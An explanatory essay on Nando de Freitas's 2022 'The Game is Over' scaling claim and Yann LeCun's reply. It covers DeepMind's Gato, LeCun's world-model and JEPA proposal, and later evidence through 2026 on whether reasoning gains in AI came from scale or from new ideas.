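# LeCun's May 2022 reply to de Freitas's claim that "The Game is Over"

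## Gato and de Freitas's claim that only scaling remained

On 14 May 2022, Nando de Freitas, a research director at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over" and that solving a list of what he called scaling challenges would deliver artificial general intelligence (AGI). Most people use AGI to mean a machine that can learn and do whatever a person can. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied to the wider debate on 17 May. According to The Decoder's *General AI through scaling*, LeCun held that scaling was necessary but not sufficient, that some fundamental concepts were still missing, and that nobody could therefore predict when machines would reach human level.

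Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, training data and computing power. Gato, a program that DeepMind had released a few days earlier, prompted the argument. It used one neural network to chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. De Freitas had overseen the project from the start.

Gato is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in large language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and training adjusts them to make the predictions fit the data better. By 2022 researchers had found scaling laws for language models. As parameters, data and computing power grow together, the error in predicting the next token falls along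 a smooth curve, close to a power law, so each tenfold increase cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. A laboratory can measure the curve on small models and use it to estimate how well a large one will perform before paying to train it.

### How Gato works

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced Gato, extended this recipe beyond text. The first step was to turn very different kinds of data into one kind of sequence. A standard tokenizer splits text into word pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, numbered from 0 to 31,999. Images are divided into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. Button presses are already whole numbers, and are represented by values from 0 to 1,023. Joint angles and motor torques vary continuously, so the encoder scales each reading to between −1 and 1 where necessary, using a logarithmic scale that keeps more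 detail near zero. It then sorts the reading into one of 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 upward to avoid overlap with the text numbers.

The pieces then follow in time order. Each step of a game or robot episode contains the observations, then a separator, then the action that the recorded player took. One transformer with 1.18 billion parameters processes all of these sequences with the same weights, whether they come from a web page or a robot arm.

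In training, the network adjusts its parameters θ to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{1024} m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here x with the index t is the token at position t in a sequence of 1,024, and p is the probability the network gave that token, given all the tokens before it. The full loss adds this sum over every sequence in a training batch. The important term is the mask m, which equals 1 if the token is text or a recorded action and 0 otherwise. The loss therefore includes errors in predicting the expert's next action but not the next camera image, so apart from text, Gato is not trained to predict what it will observe.

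Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, described Gato more loosely in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to the automatic transcript that gwern posted on Reddit, he said Gato could potentially predict any action or token and was a beginning that DeepMind could scale up "massively more". The first claim overstates what Gato did in 2022, because the mask excluded some tokens from its training loss, though the paper mentions predicting images as a possible next step.

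Most of the experts that Gato imitates were other programs. DeepMind had trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) and recorded their play. The team found it best to keep only episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. Control data of this sort made up about 85% of the training mix, and plain text less than 7%. At run time, an operator first feeds in part of a successful demonstration, which is the network's only indication of the task. The environment then supplies an observation, Gato produces an action one token at a time, and the loop repeats.

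### What the experiments found

DeepMind counted 604 training tasks. On more than 450 of them Gato scored above 50% of expert level, on a scale where 0 is an agent acting at random and 100 is the specialist. (The control tasks in the paper's own list add up to 596, so the count seems to include the eight text and image datasets.)

Half of expert level is a fairly low bar. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human in 44. At this size, then, training on many kinds of task lowered Atari performance. Reed and colleagues took the gap as a hint that a larger Gato would improve, which is plausible, though a network trained only on Atari might do better at any size. On the real robot, with block shapes that were new to it, Gato did about as well as an earlier system built for that one job. Its success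 rate was 24.5% against 23% on one set of shapes, and 50.5% against 39.3% on another. Its conversation was weak, and Reed and colleagues acknowledged that its replies were often superficial or factually wrong.

The evidence on scale itself comes from three networks, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. With the same amount of training data, larger networks had higher average scores. This is consistent with a scaling law, but three points can't establish one. They span a fifteenfold range and fit a curve that keeps rising about as well as one that is about to flatten. The scores also came from tasks that Gato had trained on, so the trend is little evidence of how scale affects performance on new tasks.

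A further problem is that prediction error on held-out data did not correlate well with scores on held-out tasks. The model card at the back of the paper gives this as the team's reason for not reporting that error. The scaling laws for language describe prediction error, so if lower error does not reliably bring better play, we can infer rather little about agents from the smooth curves for language.

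To test how well Gato's abilities carry over to new tasks, the team kept four tasks out of the training data: swinging up a pole on a cart, a simulated robot assembly job, foraging for apples in a 3D world, and Atari boxing. Ideally Gato would learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, but too little of a demonstration fits into 1,024 tokens. So the team fine-tuned the network, training it further on a small number of demonstrations. They used the 364-million-parameter version to save computing power, and compared it with versions previously trained only on the same family of tasks, only on text and images, or on nothing.

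Pretraining on all the data worked best for the pole and assembly tasks. Pretraining on only text and images didn't help with the pole and made assembly worse. In the apple task, data from the same family was enough to come close to the maximum score, and text and images also helped, possibly because that simulated world looks fairly natural. In boxing, the network that started from random parameters seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too unlike the rest of the data.

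Gato's best transfer result comes from the robot arm. Every robot in its training data stacked a red block on a blue one, and the team wanted Gato to stack blue on green. They collected 500 demonstrations with a 3D mouse, which took 2 hours and 45 minutes, and fine-tuned Gato on these and some simulated demonstrations. It then succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. That gap is too wide to be chance, though the new task was similar to the old one, with the same arm and the same kind of block.

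### De Freitas's thread

The Next Web's 13 May column *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve* (2022) compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games, rather than one game that people can play 600 ways, and concluded that AGI looked unlikely within our lifetimes. The boxing result supports that comparison, though the blue-on-green result counts against it. De Freitas answered the next day in a short thread, which The Next Web reprinted in full.

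De Freitas began, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" The remaining work, he wrote, was to make these models bigger, safer, more efficient with computing power and faster at sampling (producing output). They also needed smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of data), "INNOVATIVE DATA" and "on/offline", presumably learning both from live experience and from recordings. "Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI," he claimed. He wrote that research on these problems was needed, giving the example of S4, a network design for very long sequences, but that philosophy about symbols was not. He considered symbols tools in the world, and said large networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them.

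At the end of the thread, de Freitas writes that Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI "is right" but does not say about what. (Futurism took it to be Sutskever's remark that some networks may be slightly conscious.) De Freitas says Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is right too, except that Sutton's "bitter lesson" is sweet. He says he learned the lesson a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

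Sutton's "bitter lesson", from a 2019 essay, is that general methods that can exploit more computing power have eventually beaten methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. Reed and colleagues also cite it as a reason to build one network for everything. The lesson only partly supports de Freitas, because a different general method could win. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025) reports that Sutton came to think large language models are a dead end because they do not keep learning from their own experience. Gato is open to the same objection, since it copies recordings and then stops learning.

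De Freitas's list does more for him than the famous names do. It follows the limits that his own team had just reported quite closely:

| Item in the thread | Limit that Reed and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Smarter memory | The context holds 1,024 tokens, and one image can take more than a hundred, so Gato sometimes has only a few moments of its past to work with |
| Bigger, compute-efficient, faster at sampling | The team held Gato to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time |
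| More modalities | Gato takes in images but does not predict them |
| Innovative data | Nobody has a web-scale dataset of actions; online video is plentiful but lacks the matching commands |
| On/offline | Gato learned offline, by supervised imitation only |
| Safer | Tools for reducing harm from generalist agents are underdeveloped |

De Freitas had a respectable argument. Gato already handled text, images and motor control with a single recipe that included almost nothing designed for a particular task. Engineers could identify the causes of many of its failures, and people were already working on remedies. Larger language models had also gained a great deal from size, which is why even The Decoder, in its report on LeCun's reply, found the hope of scaling Gato understandable. But the argument assumes that the known limits are the only ones, and nothing in Gato's results supports that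 assumption.

### A narrow and a wide reading

How bold the claim is depends on how much "scale" covers. The claim could mean that bigger models alone will deliver AGI or, more broadly, that AGI will come from solving the whole list of engineering and research challenges.

The slogan at the top of the thread favours the narrow reading, as does the list, which puts "bigger" first. Much of the press read it that way. Cuthbertson (2022), in *‘The Game is Over’*, a report for The Independent, reported de Freitas as saying that Gato just needed scaling up.

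The rest of the thread and de Freitas's answers to follow-up questions, which Cuthbertson also quotes, suggest that he did not think scale alone would be enough. He said outright that research was needed, and his one example, S4, is a different network design rather than a larger version of the old one. Asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge cannot tell the machine from a person, he replied, "Far still." He wrote that safety was "probably the biggest challenge we face". Even the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who attacked the thread, granted that de Freitas knew bigger models alone would not be enough.

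De Freitas does not seem to have discussed the claim publicly since. He later joined Microsoft. In Microsoft AI's *Nando de Freitas* (2025), an interview given while he was a vice president there, he calls AI the most transformative thing humanity has experienced since language, but he does not discuss scaling.

The wide reading fits de Freitas's words better, but "innovative data" and "smarter memory" could be stretched to cover nearly any later advance, so no result could count against him. His claim has content only if the list is complete, meaning that Gato's successors need no other kind of idea to reach AGI. LeCun thought several such ideas were missing.

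## LeCun's reply, point by point

LeCun replied on Twitter and Facebook with a numbered list of what he called "a few obvious facts". He addressed "the raging debate" over recent progress in AI without naming de Freitas or Gato. But he wrote that some people may think it is enough to scale up "a giant transformer trained on sequences of tokenized inputs", which describes Gato.

Choe (2022) copied the Facebook post the same day in the blog entry *AGI vs. Human-Level AI*, and abava (2022) reproduced it a day later in *Human Level AI*. The two copies differ by a few trivial words. Both match the Twitter thread as The Decoder reported it, including the list of missing abilities and the last line, although The Decoder left out a passage on rival schools of thought.

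### The argument

| Point | LeCun's claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| (0) | "There is no such thing as AGI"; human-level AI (HLAI) may be a useful goal, but even humans are specialised | Little, since this is largely a matter of definition |
| (1) | Researchers are making some progress towards HLAI | Years of standstill |
| (2) | Scaling helps and is necessary, but it is not sufficient | A system that reaches human level through scale alone, or a small system that gets there |
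| (3) | Some fundamental concepts are still missing | A system that reaches human level with the concepts of 2022 |
| (4) | Some of them, such as generalised self-supervised learning, may be "around the corner" | Years without such a method |
| (5) | Nobody knows how many are needed | A list of missing concepts that turns out to be complete |
| (6) | So nobody can predict how long HLAI will take | No particular arrival date, because LeCun declines to forecast one |

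LeCun makes his main argument in points (2), (3), (5) and (6). He argues that scaling can't be sufficient because some concepts are missing, and that nobody can predict when human-level AI will arrive because nobody knows how many are missing.

Self-supervised learning, the example in point (4), means training a model to predict hidden or future parts of its data, without human labels. Language models already learned this way in 2022. LeCun presumably used "generalized" to mean a version that works as well on video and other sensor data as on text.

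The last step of the argument is too strong. Someone who doesn't know how many concepts are missing can still give a range of dates with probabilities attached, though point (5) implies that the range should be wide. LeCun didn't fully follow point (6) himself. He ended the post with a vague forecast that the solution is "not just around the corner", and by December 2025 he was calling people who expected AGI within a year or two "completely delusional". You can rule out early dates without knowing the right one, but you need some reason to think that the missing concepts are numerous or hard to find.

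Point (3) is also as vague as the wide reading of de Freitas's claim, since almost any later advance could count as one of the missing concepts. We can test it fairly only if LeCun said in advance what was missing. To his credit, he did, roughly in the post and in much more detail six weeks later.

His view has barely changed since. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview for the journal *Daedalus*, he rejects the view, which he says many people in AI hold, that they already have the right paradigm and only need to scale it up. He still expects the field to need "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so he and de Freitas agree that it can happen but disagree about how, and perhaps when.

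### The seven requirements

LeCun listed seven things that new concepts would have to make possible. The everyday examples here are illustrations, not his.

- **Learning how the world works by observing, like babies.** A baby who has watched balls roll behind the sofa expects the next one to come out at the other end.
- **Predicting how one's actions can influence the world.** A toddler finds out that pulling the tablecloth brings the glass closer.
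- **Learning hierarchical representations for long-term prediction.** A passenger on a train knows roughly when it will arrive without predicting every bend in the track.
- **Dealing with a world that is not completely predictable.** A driver leaves room because the cyclist ahead might swerve.
- **Predicting the effects of a sequence of actions, so as to reason and plan.** A cook starts the rice before the fish so that both are ready together.
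- **Planning hierarchically, by splitting a task into subtasks.** Moving house involves hiring a van, which involves finding your driving licence.
- **Doing all this in ways compatible with gradient-based learning.** Someone adjusting a shower turns the tap slightly, feels whether the water is better or worse, and turns it again.

The seventh is more a constraint on the method than an ability. Gradient-based learning means calculating which small change to each of a network's parameters would reduce the error, then making those changes. Nearly all modern neural networks, including Gato, learn this way.

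De Freitas's list has little in common with this one. More kinds of data and a better memory would help with several of the seven, but he doesn't mention planning or predicting the consequences of an action. He could reply that a large enough network would learn both from the right data. Their main disagreement is that de Freitas expects the existing approach to produce such abilities once researchers improve its components, while LeCun thinks machines need to learn in a different way.

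The ideas in LeCun's list predate Gato. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed the programme in February, three months earlier. It opens with one of his favourite comparisons. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems need millions of labelled examples and simulated trials and still drive less reliably. LeCun's point is that the teenager has already spent some 16 years looking at the world. He thinks those years supply the background knowledge that makes 20 hours enough, and he wants a machine to acquire it in the same way.

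### The June 2022 proposal

LeCun (2022) set out his remedy on 27 June in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. It is a position paper, a design for a machine rather than a report on one. At its centre is a world model, a learned function that takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here s is the state, a the action, t the time step, and f the world model. The agent also has a cost function C, which gives each state a number for how bad it is. Planning is then a search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost:

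$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t)$$

Suppose a robot has to push a cup onto a coaster. The cost could be the distance between the two, plus a large penalty if the cup falls off the table. The robot simulates a series of pushes in its world model, adds up the predicted costs, and adjusts the pushes to lower the total. It carries out only the first push or the first few, checks where the cup went, and plans again. LeCun points out that engineers have used this procedure, model-predictive control, since the 1950s. He wants the machine to learn the model, mostly by observation, instead of relying on equations written by an engineer.

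Gato only imitates experts. It has no cost function and isn't trained to predict what an action will do, so it needed new demonstrations before it could stack blue blocks on green ones. A planner with a good model of blocks would need only a new cost function, one that is low when the blue block sits on the green one. That is a real advantage in theory, but in 2022 nobody had built the machine LeCun proposed, while Gato could already stack blocks.

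The design also has a critic that estimates future costs, a short-term memory, and a "configurator" that sets up the other parts for the task at hand. The most basic drives, comparable to pain and hunger, are in a part of the cost function that training cannot change. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, a September 2026 paper, objects that prediction is not enough for an autonomous agent, which must also weigh values and resolve conflicts between goals. The objection is only half fair, because LeCun's design includes goals. But some of the drives he suggests, such as pleasure at seeing joy in nearby humans, would be hard to hard-wire.

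### Why not simply predict the next frame?

The hard part is learning f. An obvious method would be to train a network on a great deal of video to predict the next frame, as a language model predicts the next word. LeCun had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before transformers became dominant in language processing, and he told Manyika he was surprised that the method worked so much better for text.

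A small example shows the difficulty. A ball balanced on a ridge rolls to position −1 or +1 with equal chance, and a network has to predict where it will end up. Training penalises the square of the error. If the network answers c, its expected penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c+1)^2 = c^2 + 1$$

This is smallest at c = 0, so the network learns to predict 0, where the ball never is. Predicting either of the true positions would double the average squared error. In general, the best single prediction under squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, and the average of many possible video frames is a blur. Dawid and LeCun (2023) give this explanation for blurry predictions in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, a set of lecture notes on the proposal.

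A language model avoids the problem by giving every possible next token a probability instead of producing a single answer. If "left" and "right" are equally likely to come next, it gives each a probability of one half. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it needs 32,000 numbers that add up to 1, which is easy to compute.

Such a list is impossible for images. One greyscale patch of 16 by 16 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10^616 possible versions, and a frame contains many patches. Nobody can assign a probability to each version or check that the probabilities sum to 1. LeCun therefore calls a distribution over video frames intractable.

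The size of the space rules out listing a probability for every possible frame, but it doesn't rule out a network that generates plausible frames. Dawid and LeCun say that a distribution over the next hundred words is equally infeasible, yet language models write hundred-word passages by choosing one token at a time, each based on the earlier ones, without listing every possible passage. A network can build up an image from tokens in the same way.

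LeCun's better argument is practical. He told Manyika that people have tried to "tokenize the world" and that it doesn't work very well, because much of what appears in the next video frame is not in the previous ones. In Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he gives the example of an object that you know will fall, but not in exactly which direction. A system that has to predict every detail uses its resources on the details it can't predict. Better video models could refute this argument, but not the counting argument.

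### JEPA and the danger of collapse

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of the future and not the future frame itself. Let x be a piece of video and y what comes next. One network, the encoder, turns x into a list of numbers s with index x, its representation, and an encoder does the same for y. A second network, the predictor, then tries to get from the first representation to the second. In a simple form the loss is

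$$\text{loss} = \lVert s_y - \text{Pred}(s_x, z) \rVert^2 + \text{penalties}$$

The extra input z is a latent variable that represents whatever the past doesn't determine about the future. The predictor also needs the action as an input to serve as a world model for planning.

In the ball example, the encoder can leave out which side the ball lands on and keep only the fact that it has rolled off the ridge, which is perfectly predictable. Or z can take two values, one for each side, so that the predictor outputs −1 for one value and +1 for the other, instead of 0.

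Without the penalties, the encoders could output the same constant for every video. The prediction error would then be zero, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy that Dawid and LeCun describe, VICReg, measures the standard deviation of each number in the representation across a batch of different examples. If it falls below 1, the loss goes up by the shortfall, so a constant encoder incurs the full penalty on every number. Another term penalizes numbers that duplicate each other. The system also needs a limit on how much information z can hold, because otherwise z could contain the answer.

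For longer horizons, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs. The lower levels make detailed predictions over short periods, and the upper levels make coarser ones over longer periods. A planner could then plan the outline of a task at the upper levels and the movements at the lower levels. This hierarchical planning is the sixth item on his list.

JEPA may discard information that a planner needs. Its training favours representations that are easy to predict, but unpredictable things can matter a lot. For example, a goalkeeper facing a penalty kick can't predict which side the ball will go to, yet hardly any other information matters as much. The training penalties and the latent variable are supposed to preserve such information, but whether they do so in practice has to be tested by experiment.

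### The rival camps

LeCun's post mentions three schools of thought besides the believers in scaled-up transformers. One holds that "reward is enough". David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Rich Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" de Freitas had praised, proposed in 2021 that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward an agent gets from its environment. On that view, perception, language and planning would all develop because they help the agent earn reward.

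LeCun doubts this mainly because reward carries little information. Dawid and LeCun estimate that a training example provides a few bits in reinforcement learning, and only some of the time, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits with human labels and millions in self-supervised learning. An agent can make up for this in a game by playing it over and over, but it can't learn to drive a car that way. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) separately objects that a single number can't properly represent several conflicting objectives. That objection also applies to LeCun's cost function, which reduces everything to one number.

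Another camp doubts that gradient-based learning is part of the solution. Choe, who agreed with most of the post, had some sympathy for this view. He pointed to evolutionary methods, which typically try variations and keep the best, and was not sure that optimising an objective could fully describe intelligence. He also noted that LeCun had left out evolution and the body. That is a fair criticism of the comparison with babies, who don't start from random parameters.

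The remaining camp wants explicit symbols, meaning variables and rules like those of algebra. Marcus, its best-known advocate in this debate, favours hybrids of symbols and neural networks. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* he accepts that a machine might learn to manipulate symbols, but suspects that engineers will have to build in that ability or something that leads to it. LeCun would rather have the machine learn as much as possible, and in his June paper he warns that logic-based reasoning is hard to combine with gradients. Marcus thinks their programmes are otherwise remarkably close. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (2022) he pairs seven of LeCun's recent statements with earlier ones, nearly all his own, and complains that LeCun had dismissed his 2018 paper as "mostly wrong" and was now repeating it without credit. The closest pair is a remark about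 a ladder that will never reach the moon, which Marcus had published in 2012; the pair on reinforcement learning is much looser. LeCun claims no priority for the ideas in his June paper, but that general disclaimer does not credit Marcus.

### Is there such a thing as AGI?

LeCun has kept returning to point (0), though it looks like a quibble. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that general intelligence is "complete BS", and Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange.

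LeCun argues that evolution equipped humans for a certain range of tasks, and that they seem general to themselves only because they don't notice what they can't do. In chess, for example, cheap computers beat humans easily because humans lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Robots, meanwhile, struggle with things that any cat can do.

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he called the brain general because, like a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer), it could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess or build a 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

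LeCun and three co-authors responded in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They write that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, real people have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

They are right that Hassabis's theoretical standard is too easy to meet, since even a very slow home computer with unlimited memory would satisfy it. But their own standard is too hard, because almost all possible problems are patternless and nobody is worse off for being unable to solve them. Hassabis's example of the 747 is also a problem for their claim that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved for, since that range would have to include aircraft design. "General" is a reasonable word for something that can learn a very wide range of useful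 tasks, even if it plays chess badly.

The argument with de Freitas depends little on the word "AGI". LeCun told Manyika that people who say AGI really mean human-level AI, and de Freitas's claim is unchanged if that term is used instead. The dispute over the word also divides people differently from the dispute over scaling. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis and LeCun, speaking separately, both said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence. The threshold for "AGI" also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, who worked on Gato and now co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder.

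The definition matters for how to measure progress. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with a different goal, a system that can learn to outdo humans at anything important that they do. They would measure progress by how quickly the system picks up new tasks. Many definitions of AGI cover only what a system can already do. A machine that needed a million practice drives to match a teenager with 20 hours of lessons could pass a driving test and still do very badly on LeCun's measure.

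## Reasoning and planning since 2022: more scale or new ideas?

Two of LeCun's seven requirements are planning a sequence of actions and splitting a task into subtasks. Language models now do enough of both in mathematics and programming to have beaten nearly every forecast. It is less clear whether this progress came from scale, which would support de Freitas, or took a new idea, which would support LeCun.

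### What the models can do

Progress was fastest in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best score at 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, a more optimistic forecast than most. Researchers also expected AI to take decades to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that this would not happen until about 2054.

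The Riemann hypothesis is on that list, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the number of primes up to n stays within about √n of what you would expect if they were scattered at random. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library have confirmed that the proof is correct.

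*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Alpöge's own account of the work. Alpöge chose to combine two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and found the right full-scale setting to try them in. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He says one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a chain of certain constructions should be, would be enough to astonish other mathematicians. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. So, as Alpöge remembers it, Claude did most of the hard part after an expert had picked the direction. Nobody has tested how far Claude would have got with a less gifted partner, or with none.

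For programming, the usual yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can finish at a given success rate. Most forecasters expected a horizon of three hours at 80% success by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that models got there in April. METR published an update in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. (METR's headline figures normally use 50% success, so the week and the three hours probably don't compare directly.)

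A model probably has to break a week's work into parts to finish it, so this bears on LeCun's demand for planning by subtasks. But benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google observe in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Even a much shorter horizon is still far beyond anything language models could do in 2022.

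### How a model learns to reason

The clearest public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. They gave it no worked solutions to imitate and trained it by repeating the following loop 10,400 times.

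1. Pick 32 questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems and programming exercises. The prompt asks the model to write out its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. Have the model answer each question 16 times. Because it samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities, the 16 attempts differ.
3. Let a program mark the attempts. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, and runs computer code against a set of tests. There is a small extra check that the attempt follows the required format. Nobody marks the reasoning itself.
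4. Adjust the parameters so that every token in a better-than-average attempt becomes more likely, and every token in a worse-than-average one less likely.

"Better than average" has an exact meaning here. If attempt i earns reward r with index i, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage rises to +3.87, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. Two other terms in the formula limit how much any single update changes the model.

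If all 16 attempts fail, they all earn the same reward, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. Scale matters here because a small or badly trained network would almost never produce the right answer to a hard problem.

DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high school math students. The base model got 15.6% of the answers right on average. After the loop, it got 77.9% with the same number of parameters, well above the average human competitor. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

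The model's answers also grew much longer during training. It began to check its work, back up and try other routes, and the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. No one had directly trained it to do these things, but they led to more correct answers, so the training loop reinforced them. After step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped at once. So part of the gain came from using more computing power on each question, which is a kind of scaling, though not the kind Gato's team had measured.

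Guo and colleagues conclude that the pretrained network already had the potential for this ability, so the loop may have brought it out rather than created it. The base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The loop added little information by comparison. The whole run produced about 5.3 million attempts, and marking each one right or wrong gives at most one bit, for a total of less than a megabyte, against 14.8 trillion tokens of text. This fits LeCun's view that rewards carry too little information for most learning to come from them. Still, the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% is very large, and it is useful to anyone who needs the right answer, even if the ability was latent.

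Imitation did worse, at least with few examples. For the public version, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable, conversational examples. The AIME score at that stage was 59.0%, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. Further training raised it to a final 79.8%.

### Compute, algorithms or data?

DeepSeek's experiment holds the base model fixed, which makes it good evidence about one model. For the industry as a whole there is now a rough equivalent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss, the error in predicting the next token of text, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes later. Two models with the same loss but different abilities must therefore owe the difference to something after pretraining. The Japanese news site oaoage lists some of the figures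 from Kaplan's article in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), including these for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The o-series models are OpenAI's first reasoning models, while GPT-4.5 was the company's attempt to improve mainly through bigger pretraining. Bigger pretraining added 10 points over GPT-4o, and reasoning training added 15.5 with no change in the loss. Scaling helped, as LeCun allows in point (2), but reasoning training helped more.

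The timing of recent progress suggests that reasoning models mattered. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that the capability trend for the best models became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, and nostalgebraist suspects it is a delayed version of the same effect. Others attribute Anthropic's change to AI agents helping to write the code, and we can't tell from the published trends which explanation is right.

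Pretraining still matters, though. Cotra and Denain (2026) show in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The cause could be more compute, better data or better algorithms, and the loss curve alone doesn't show which.

Anthropic has been unusually open on that question. Kaplan writes that recent growth in what models can do has come mostly from better algorithms. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports, and some were the best in the world when they came out. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish says much the same in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both add that compute remains essential.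 Finding a better algorithm takes a lot of it, because researchers have to try many that don't work, and the size of the final training run doesn't include that compute.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Each company's explanation may be correct for its own work.

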